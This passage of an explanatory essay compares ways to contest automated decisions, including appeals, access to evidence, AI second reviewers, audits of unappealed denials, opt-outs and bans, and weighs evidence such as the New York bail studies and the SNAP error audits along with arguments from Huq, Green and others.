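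The quality of the organization's explanation made almost no difference. Among people with access to evidence, 94% won whether they received a detailed explanation or none. The four people who received a detailed explanation but no access to evidence all lost.

These numbers can't show how much access helps. Lawyers turn away clients whose claims they can't prove, and they may drop a case when the evidence reveals nothing wrong. Judges may also order disclosure more readily when a case already looks strong. Stewart acknowledges all this and doesn't claim that access caused the wins.

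The way Stewart classified cases adds to the problem. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if people could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general. Strong cases tend to contain specific claims, so this rule creates some of the association by itself. Stewart also coded every case alone, and one table lists 11 finished cases without access while another lists 13.

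Access didn't always decide the outcome. The only win without access came after California locked many people out of unemployment benefits and then backed down under public pressure, so nobody had to prove an error. People who sued online platforms lost all six of their cases despite full access, because a US law known as Section 230 shields platforms from many claims regardless of the evidence.

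### What the Dun & Bradstreet judgment entitles people to know

In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, the agency gave her a score that suggested very good credit and said it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her.

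The Court held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the automated decision, so that they can contest it. If Dana lived in Rotterdam and the software decided alone, she could ask for:

- the personal data that the lender holds about her, so that she can check it
- an account of which data the software used, and how
- the procedure and principles that the lender "actually applied", in clear and concise language

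The lender couldn't satisfy the last two by sending Dana an algorithm or describing every step of the calculation, because she probably wouldn't understand either. If it claimed the method was a trade secret, it would have to hand the disputed information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much she could see. The judgment rules out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

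This is nearly everything Dana needs when the error is a wrong fact. It should also expose many misapplied rules, since an honest account of what the software did would mention that it used one month's income. It helps much less with a mistaken prediction. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. That is a counterfactual explanation, and it has all the weaknesses Freiesleben and colleagues describe.

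CK's case also shows why people need a way to check the explanation they are given. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the agency to disclose the formula, the value it gave each factor, and a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year. CK could then have tested whether the agency's explanation was true. The Court of Justice of the European Union didn't adopt the expert's proposed disclosures, so someone who suspects a false explanation may depend on a regulator or judge to check it.

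### Evidence the software never had

Even a true and complete explanation covers only the information that the software used. Freiesleben and colleagues use the term "overruling evidence" for facts outside the system's inputs that would reverse the decision if considered. For example, software might flag a student for cheating because of how her essay reads. She can produce handwritten notes, early drafts and the document's version history, none of which was among the software's inputs.

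Huang and Grote give a medical example in which a model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue, so the pattern is reasonable. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. To win his appeal, he has to know about his diagnosis, see that the model relied on his diet, and understand why the diagnosis undermines that inference. Many people would need a doctor or case worker to make that connection.

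The reviewer then has to decide how much the new fact matters. If Dana sends in her contract with the delivery firm, he has to estimate without a model whether it lowers her risk of default from 30% to 25%, which is still too high, or to 10%. He may not estimate this well.

Freiesleben and colleagues state as a theorem that, for any approval threshold, extra evidence never increases an ideal decision maker's expected number of mistakes, but their proof works only for a threshold of 50%. Suppose a lender approves people only if their chance of repaying is above 80%, and 100 couriers each have an 85% chance. It approves them all, and on average 15 don't repay. New evidence then shows that 50 of them are certain to repay and the other 50 have a 70% chance. The lender now refuses the second group, 35 of whom would have repaid, so its expected mistakes rise from 15 to 35.

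The lender is still better off by its own standards. A threshold of 80% implies that a default is four times as bad as a wrongful refusal, so 15 defaults outweigh 35 wrongful refusals by 60 to 35. But a strict lender that gathers more evidence about everyone may turn away more good borrowers.

Appeals mostly avoid this danger because the reviewer reopens only refusals, so new evidence can help Dana but can't take away another courier's approval. Applicants send only the evidence that favors them, though, so a sensible reviewer has to allow for what they left out.

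### Time, independence and power

Extra evidence also takes time to check. Du, Li and Huang (2026), in *Reviewing the Reviewer*, studied appeals by sellers against restrictions on a large online marketplace. (Two of the three authors work at Amazon.) One employee decides each appeal, and a second reviews the rejections. Du and colleagues report that the second reviewers often overturn rejections because they make more checks, such as looking up a supplier or confirming that an invoice is genuine, not because they reason better about the same documents.

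Overturned cases involved 144% more checks on average than the others. If a typical upheld rejection took five checks, a typical reversal would take about twelve. Reviewers may record more of their checks when they reverse a colleague, so the true gap could be smaller. But a reviewer with five minutes per file would struggle to do this many checks, and Cigna's doctors, who averaged 1.2 seconds per file, had no time for any.

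The evidence that reviewers need independence is less direct. British disability tribunals, which are separate from the department that makes the first decision, often overturned decisions on much the same facts, while Michigan's fraud investigators often repeated the computer's averaging mistake. Other things also differed, such as the tribunals' hearings, so neither example isolates the effect of independence.

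A reviewer also needs the power to change the result, and most of the laws on appeals at least mention this power. The tribunal that heard Robodebt appeals could change each debt but couldn't stop the department from averaging everyone else's income, so its members kept correcting the same mistake.

### When the reviewer also uses AI

Du and colleagues then built an AI system for the second review. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from 2025, agreed with the human second reviewer in 70.8% of test cases when used alone. When the researchers let it ask for more information instead of forcing it to decide, agreement rose to 87.5%. The full system, which also used the checks that had settled similar past appeals, reached 95.8%. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 24 cases, in which the model alone would have matched the human 17 times and the full system 23 times.

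The marketplace then ran the system on live appeals. The system's decision matched the human reviewer's in 132 of the first 136 cases, or 97.1%, although the paper's abstract gives 96.3%. It never reinstated a seller whom the human kept blocked. The detailed figures imply that in one of the four remaining cases the system would have kept a seller blocked whom the human reinstated, and that in the other three it requested more information when the human simply rejected the appeal.

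All of these figures measure agreement with a human, not whether the decision was right. If the human reviewers wrongly keep honest sellers off the site, a system that copies them perfectly will score 100%.

Du and colleagues attribute the disagreements to checks that only humans could make, such as inspecting stock in a warehouse. A stronger model would have had the same problem unless the company also gave it a way to make those checks. Being able to ask for more information is valuable for the same reason, and human loan reviewers should be able to do so too.

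An AI reviewer corrects far fewer errors if it makes the same mistakes as the first system. Suppose the lender's software wrongly refuses 1,000 people, and a second model wrongly refuses 10% of good applicants. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the second will approve about 900 of the 1,000. But if the lender trained both models on the same records and gave them the same file on each applicant, the second might repeat nearly all the refusals, and its agreement would be little evidence that they were correct.

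Errors survive review when they come from something the two systems share. If both read a credit file that includes somebody else's debt, even an excellent second model will go wrong. If the lender gives both the same mistaken instruction about income, both will follow it. A differently trained model is most useful for borderline predictions, where a developer's arbitrary choices may have decided the result. To correct wrong facts, the lender would do better to have the AI reviewer contact the old bank or ask Dana.

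A human who reads an AI summary of the appeal has a milder version of this problem. If the summary leaves out the delivery contract, he may never learn that it exists.

### Deciding again without seeing the first answer

One way to get a real second opinion is blind review, where the reviewer decides the case without seeing the software's score or result. The mock-trial experiment by Agudo and colleagues suggests this would help, since wrong AI assessments did more harm when people saw them before making their own judgment. But neither that experiment nor the studies of overrides tested blind review of real appeals.

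It is also hard to hide the software's decision from a reviewer on appeal, because he knows the software refused everyone who appeals. The lender could mix some approved applications into his pile. This would take extra time, but it would show how often he refuses people the software had approved, and so whether he is simply stricter or more lenient than the software.

### Auditing the decisions nobody appeals

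Blind review still covers only people who complain, while the SNAP audits, which are well established, also cover people who don't. Under the federal rule in eCFR's *Review of negative cases*, an auditor looks for documents that support the specific reason the state gave for a denial, suspension or termination. If the file isn't enough, the auditor can contact the household. If the auditor still can't verify the reason, the decision counts as invalid.

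In fiscal year 2023, 17% of the decisions were inaccurate. Some of these households may still have been ineligible for a reason the state didn't give. A more widely quoted figure, 44.5%, also includes faulty notices and procedures. In 2024 this broader rate was 43.81% nationally and ranged from 7% in South Dakota to 82% in Georgia, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025).

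An audit like this estimates how many unappealed decisions were wrong, which appeal statistics leave out, and it doesn't need to be large. If auditors check 400 random denials and find 68 errors, the error rate is 17%, give or take about 4 percentage points. We would learn far more about Medicare Advantage's unappealed denials from a sample of that size than from the program's overturn rate.

But measuring errors doesn't reduce them. The broader SNAP error rate rose from 23% in 2016 to about 45% in 2023 while the audits continued (with a gap during the pandemic). Incentives may be part of the reason. The federal government penalizes states for a high payment error rate. FRAC (2026), an American anti-hunger group, notes that this rate leaves out benefits that states wrongly denied altogether. Congress also ended the program's performance bonuses in 2018. FRAC argues that the system now punishes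 states for paying the wrong amount without rewarding them for helping eligible people get benefits. A state that wants to avoid penalties could therefore become too quick to refuse applicants.

### Repairing every similar case

The SNAP rule requires states to fix the errors that auditors find "on an individual case basis". If a state wrongly denied 17,000 households and the auditors' sample included 68 of them, this process would restore benefits to those 68. To reach the others, the state would have to work out what caused each error and search its records for other cases with the same cause.

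Software makes it easier to find other people affected by the same error, because it usually treats everyone the same way. Once a reviewer discovers that the lender divided Dana's payments by one month's income, the lender can rerun every refusal with the twelve-month average and contact everyone who now passes. It can do much the same with some wrong facts, for instance if a credit agency failed to record repayments from a particular bank, but a one-off typing error has no similar cases to find.

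Michigan's mass reversal of fraud findings shows that errors can be corrected on this scale, but it doesn't show how well routine correction would work at an agency that nobody was forcing to do it.

Mistaken predictions need a different kind of check. The lender could approve a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse and see whether they repay. Suppose it approves 200 couriers whom the software would refuse because it predicts that 30% will default. If only 30 of the 200 default, the true rate is probably between 10% and 20%, so the software has greatly overestimated the risk of lending to couriers like Dana. At $6,000 a loan, those 30 defaults would cost the lender at most $180,000. That is a lot of money, but a lender that refuses thousands of couriers a year might earn it back by lending to the good customers it has been turning away.

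## When does refusal protect people better, and what does it cost?

While the lender tests its predictions on 200 randomly approved couriers, the software keeps rejecting everyone else. A courier who opts out of the automated decision doesn't have to wait for the lender to find the fault. But she gets a loan officer's decision instead, which may take longer and could be worse.

### Where refusal has the advantage

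Refusal helps most when a later correction can't undo the harm. Someone who wins an appeal after four months in jail gets out, but doesn't get back the four months or the job they lost. The case for refusal is much weaker for a loan that the applicant could just as well receive next month.

Refusing automated decisions also limits the damage from a fault that many decisions share. Suppose five lenders each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their loan officers make unrelated mistakes, a good applicant who tries all five has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being rejected every time. If all five lenders use the same software on the same data, the chance is 1 in 10. Real loan officers read the same credit files and share some prejudices, so the true gap is smaller. A shared fault is easier to repair once somebody finds it, but in Michigan and Australia that took years.

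A ban on automation protects people who would never appeal, but an opt-out may not. A Michigan claimant who never saw the fraud questionnaire in her electronic mailbox probably wouldn't have seen a notice about opting out either. If the state had made investigators handle every case, she would have had some protection without doing anything. But investigators' fraud findings were also wrong about 44% of the time.

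### How many people opt out?

There is little evidence on how often people refuse automated decisions. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the White House published in 2022, says people should be able to choose a human alternative where appropriate. *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2024) points out that researchers have studied humans and automated systems working together more than they have studied people choosing between the two.

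European experience suggests that few people will use such a right. The EU had a similar provision before the GDPR. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) calls that provision a "dead letter" and says the GDPR's version may not see much use either. Courts and regulators have applied Article 22 to SCHUFA and Uber, but those cases don't show how many individuals ask for a human.

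The best figure for how many people would opt out of automation comes from hiring. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports an experiment with 70,000 applicants for real jobs, each interviewed by either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Among applicants who could choose, 78% picked the AI, according to Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), so at most 22% wanted a human. These applicants weren't refusing an automated decision, because human recruiters made the hiring decision either way. They were also offered the choice directly, and far fewer people would probably use an opt-out that they had to find in a privacy notice.

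Insisting on a human can put people at a disadvantage. Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to get an offer. Applicants with lower test scores also chose the AI more often, so an employer who knew this could treat the choice as a hint about ability. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes further research on this signal. Lenders might likewise suspect that people who avoid the software have something to hide.

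The people who escape automation may be those who need the least protection. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for the human treatment that elites can get while everyone else deals with machines, and gives examples from legal services and content moderation. If influential people opt out, an institution may also face less pressure to fix the software for everyone else.

### How New York's bail judges compared with an algorithm

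The value of refusal depends on how well humans decide without the software. The main evidence is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which compared New York City judges' bail decisions with the predictions of a machine learning model that the judges never saw.

The researchers trained the model on the records of released defendants and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to jail. They estimated how jailed defendants would have behaved by using the near-random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges, as Angelova and colleagues later did. Even the most lenient judges jailed some defendants, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how those defendants would have behaved.

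Using the model could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. With a 41.9% reduction, a court that jailed 1,000 people would have jailed about 580 instead. Some of those 580 would have been people whom the judges released, so more than 420 of the original 1,000 would have gone free.

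The judges made errors that a more consistent decision maker could have avoided. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk, not just the next most dangerous. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor crimes and to treat low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous. A model that only imitated the judges' decisions did better than the judges, which suggests that they often reacted to irrelevant details.

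The model could have achieved these gains while reducing racial disparities. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) argues that Black and Hispanic defendants would benefit most from fewer detentions, since they account for nearly 90% of jail stays. Banning such a model could therefore hurt the people whom supporters of the ban want to protect.

These results assume that the model replaces the judges, whereas real courts keep the judge, who may ignore the model's advice. The simulation also treats bail as a question of risk alone, although allowing for defendants' employment and marital status didn't remove the gains.

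Later work weakens the case for replacing judges but still leaves a serious problem with their decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in Rambachan's analysis of the same data, replacing only the decisions where judges made systematic mistakes clearly improved outcomes. Replacing all the decisions was better or worse depending on how one weighs jailing people against missed court dates. The Dane County judges set less needless cash bail than their tool recommended, so the New York gains don't carry over to every tool. But most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their tool.

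Bail decisions also suit software better than many others, because courts have a lot of data and a fairly clear outcome to predict. In Michigan, decisions about whether someone had committed fraud were much worse when the computer made them alone than when it was used with an investigator.

### Inconsistent humans and a better way to find lead pipes

Human decisions can also depend heavily on who makes them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that studies of asylum and immigration cases have found extreme differences between judges, even where courts assigned the cases at random. Some judges also seem to commit the gambler's fallacy, treating a refusal as more likely to be right after a run of approvals.

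In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq gives an example from federal sentencing. Sentencing guidelines work like a simple algorithm, and US federal judges had to follow them until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply and almost doubled in some places. Huq doubts that this happened because judges were adapting sentences to each person's circumstances, partly because some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

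Refusing a good tool can also harm people directly. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. The people who took over found that a much smaller share of the pipes they checked were defective. Residents had reasons to distrust officials about water, but households with lead pipes were worse off if workers dug elsewhere.

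In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist more on human involvement as the stakes rise, given the evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care and transportation. Higher stakes make mistakes worse whether a human or software makes them, so irreversible harm is a reason to refuse automated decisions only if human decision-makers would cause less of it.

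### Comparing an opt-out, a ban and an appeal

Suppose again that the lender's software decides 100,000 applications and wrongs 10% of the applicants, while loan officers would wrong 6%. If a random 5% of applicants opt out, the software wrongs 9,500 of the remaining 95,000 and the officers wrong 300 of the 5,000 who opted out, for a total of 9,800, or 9.8%. A ban on the software would reduce that to 6%. Appeals in the earlier example left 9.29%, including 0.09% who got loans they shouldn't have.

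In general, the error rate with an opt-out is:

*e* − *o*(*m* − *h*)

Here *e* is the software's error rate for everyone, *o* is the share of people who opt out, and *m* and *h* are the error rates the software and the humans would have for those people. An opt-out reduces errors only if humans would make fewer errors than the software in those people's cases.

The table shows how the ranking changes if the loan officers are worse, or if the people who opt out are unusually likely to be wrongly denied a loan. It assumes appeals work equally well in both columns.

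| Arrangement | Loan officers err in 6% of cases | Loan officers err in 15% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 10% | 10% |
| Random 5% opt out | 9.8% | 10.25% |
| 5% opt out, 40% of whom the software would have wronged | 8.3% | 8.75% |
| Appeals | 9.29% | 9.29% |
| Ban | 6% | 15% |

If people opt out at random and officers err in 6% of cases, about 18% of applicants would have to opt out to reduce errors as much as the appeals do. If 22% opted out, as in the hiring experiment, the error rate would fall to about 9.1%, slightly lower than with appeals.

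Far fewer people need to opt out if those who do are the ones the software is most likely to wrong. If only 5% opt out, opting out protects as many people as appeals do when the software would have wronged about one in five of those who opted out. Some people may know they are at risk, such as a man whose credit file keeps getting mixed up with his brother's, or a patient from a group for which a medical model is known to work badly. But many of the people Michigan falsely accused had no reason to expect trouble.

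If the 5% who opt out are instead mostly well-off people, and the software would have wronged only 2% of them, total errors rise to 10.2%, even though loan officers make fewer errors than the software on average.

### Counting the harm before a correction

Error rates leave out what people lose while they wait. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs an applicant $1,000 if it stands and $300 if an appeal reverses it, and waiting for a loan officer costs $10. Ignoring undeserved loans, and with officers who err in 6% of cases, the total costs for 100,000 applicants are:

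- **Appeals:** 9,200 refusals at $1,000 and 800 at $300, or $9.44 million
- **A random 5% opt out:** 9,800 refusals at $1,000 and 5,000 waits at $10, or $9.85 million
- **A ban:** 6,000 refusals at $1,000 and 100,000 waits at $10, or $7 million

If corrections come too late to help, a reversed refusal also costs $1,000, and the appeals total rises to $10 million. The opt-out is then the better choice, even though it leaves more errors uncorrected. It becomes better once a reversed refusal costs more than about $810, roughly four-fifths of the full harm.

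If waiting for an officer costs each applicant $35 instead of $10, the ban costs $9.5 million, slightly more than appeals. Most of the extra cost falls on people whom the software would have treated correctly. A legislature might still prefer the ban because 100,000 small delays are easier to bear than a few thousand ruined businesses, but it can't justify that choice by the number of errors alone.

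### Huq's doubts about a right to a human

Huq opposes a general right to a human decision, but his argument covers only decisions that agencies make in large numbers and with enough past data to predict well, such as those about bail and welfare. He doesn't think machines can currently make decisions with a moral element, so his argument excludes much of what courts do at trial.

He takes seriously the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. A right to a human seems to be what she needed.

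Huq replies that the people who ask for a human won't all be like Taylor. Wealth and education may be better predictors of who asks than the strength of their case, and some people will give false information that a reviewer can't easily detect. A reviewer who helps Taylor may therefore also approve people who don't qualify, at the expense of others who need the housing. Huq also points to the poor record of overrides.

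This argument counts against appeals as much as against refusal. In fact, Huq thinks a right to a human decision makes most sense as a right to human involvement after the machine has classified somebody. But he relies heavily on overrides, so he may understate what a reviewer on appeal could do for someone like Taylor.

His other objection is that correcting individual decisions can delay fixing the software. If the software leaves out an important fact, the agency should add it for everyone instead of making an exception for each person who complains. He suggests replacing the right to a human with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", meaning at least that the tool doesn't rely on flawed data and performs as well as the industry expects.

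Somebody has to enforce a right to good software. Huq accepts that many government tools are highly flawed, and a claimant in Michigan in 2014 would have gained nothing from this right until a court or regulator made the state comply. Opting out would have helped her at once, if a competent investigator had then taken her case. Refusal is therefore most useful before anyone has shown that a tool works.

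Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees that the right has failed to ensure accuracy or protect dignity. He proposes involving humans "before, after, and above the loop" instead of requiring one to take part in every decision. People would then lose the right to refuse automated decisions but could still appeal them, since appeals are one way to involve humans afterward.

### Contesting a decision as well as regulating the system

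In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for both rules for the system as a whole and an individual right to contest AI decisions. They base this right on the American tradition of due process, under which the government must treat people fairly before or after it takes something from them.

They distinguish rights to contest in two ways. The law can set a precise rule, such as giving Dana's lender 45 days to answer, or a broad standard, such as requiring an answer within a reasonable time. It can also emphasize procedure, which guarantees Dana a hearing, or substance, which also determines when she should win, for example whenever the lender counted a debt she had already repaid. A purely procedural right with a broad standard is the easiest for a company to satisfy without changing any decisions.

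Audits can't replace a right like this. An audit may show that 17% of refusals are wrong, but it can't identify the wrong ones outside its sample. Dana's complaint identifies one of them. Huq could answer that it identifies only that one, and the failures in Michigan and Australia support him. But those failures are a reason to make agencies act on what they learn from appeals, not to stop hearing appeals.

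Institutions can offer both refusal and appeals. In the lending example, if a random 5% opt out and everyone else can appeal, the error rate falls to about 9.1%. Human decisions need appeals too. If loan officers who err in 6% of cases make every decision and people can appeal, the error rate falls to about 5.6%.

### Should an agency have to justify the tool first?

Green (2022) objects in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that promising human oversight can make a bad tool seem acceptable. He examined 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, while most of the evidence suggests people can't.

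One of Green's examples is from Detroit, where officers arrested an innocent Black man after the police department's facial recognition system made a false match. The police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the leaders who chose to use it deserved more of the blame than the officers did.

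He also finds a contradiction in the *Loomis* judgment. The Wisconsin court praised risk scores for improving sentencing but upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it anyway. If the scores don't change any sentences, there is no reason to use them, and if they do, the court should have asked whether they were good enough.

Green studies human judgment at the moment an algorithm makes its recommendation, so most of his evidence concerns overrides. His worry about false comfort also applies to appeals. A business can point to its appeals process to defend using a flawed system, much as the department behind Robodebt pointed to the tribunal members who had accepted averaging.

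He proposes that an agency justify a tool before using it, in two stages. It would first publish a report on whether the tool belongs in the decision at all. Some uses, which he thinks should include facial recognition by police, would be off limits however accurate the tool was. For others, the answer would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
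|---|---|---|
| **Untrustworthy tool** | Humans decide, and use the tool only if tests show it helps | Humans decide alone |
| **Trustworthy tool** | The tool decides, alone or mostly | Humans decide, and use the tool only if tests show it helps |

If the agency planned to rely on human oversight, it would have to test the oversight too, first with laypeople and then with the staff who would do the job. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would have to approve the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use without the city council's approval.

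Green's process would protect people who never opt out or appeal, which neither individual right can do. It might well have stopped Robodebt, since the department would have had to explain in public why the law allowed averaging. But an elected body may approve a poor tool because it saves money. Green also designed the process for governments, so it wouldn't cover Dana's lender.

Under the proposal, software also has to meet a higher standard of proof than the humans it would replace. New York's judges never had to show that they could identify risky defendants before a city let them decide on bail. Green answers that relying on humans doesn't have to mean leaving their discretion unchecked. But he and Kleinberg and colleagues disagree about what a bail decision involves. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the judge only has to predict, which would put a good model in the bottom left of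 the table. Green thinks judges have to balance risk against other things, which would move bail to the right and leave it with humans.

### The wish to be judged by a person

Some arguments for refusal don't depend on accuracy. Solove and Matsumi, for example, raise a moral objection that a lower error rate wouldn't answer.

Huq doubts that human decisions are more dignified than automated ones. A welfare applicant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who has only a few minutes and may dislike her. She might well prefer a machine that can't look down on her. Huq also suspects that machine decisions make people uncomfortable partly because they are unfamiliar, and that our children may find them ordinary. The Regulatory Review similarly suggests that people may one day ask for AI to make government decisions.

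*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,919 American job seekers compared pairs of hiring systems and said which they would rather face. The experiment randomly varied who made the decision, whether applicants could opt out or appeal, and whether the system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants.

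People were 15.6 percentage points more likely to choose a system if it offered an appeal, and 12.9 points more likely if it offered an opt-out. These effects stayed nearly the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. This suggests that people didn't want these rights only to correct mistakes, since they would then have valued them more when the system made more mistakes.

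This fits the idea that people value a say for its own sake but doesn't prove it. The descriptions didn't explain how well the appeals worked, so participants may have assumed that a worse system would have worse appeals. Even the best system rejected one in ten qualified applicants, which left many errors for appeals to correct.

People also valued appeal slightly more than refusal. They most wanted a human to make the decision in the first place, which raised their chance of choosing a system by 27.2 percentage points, about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. The choices were hypothetical, and people might tolerate fewer errors in exchange for a human decision when a real job is at stake. In the field experiment, most applicants chose an AI interviewer, but a human still made the hiring decision, so the two findings are compatible.

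If many people would accept more mistakes to have a human decide, a legislature could reasonably give them that option even where software is more accurate. But respect for people's wishes is a better argument for an opt-out than for a ban, because a ban would also impose a human decision-maker on people who don't want one, such as a welfare applicant who would rather not explain her life to another person.
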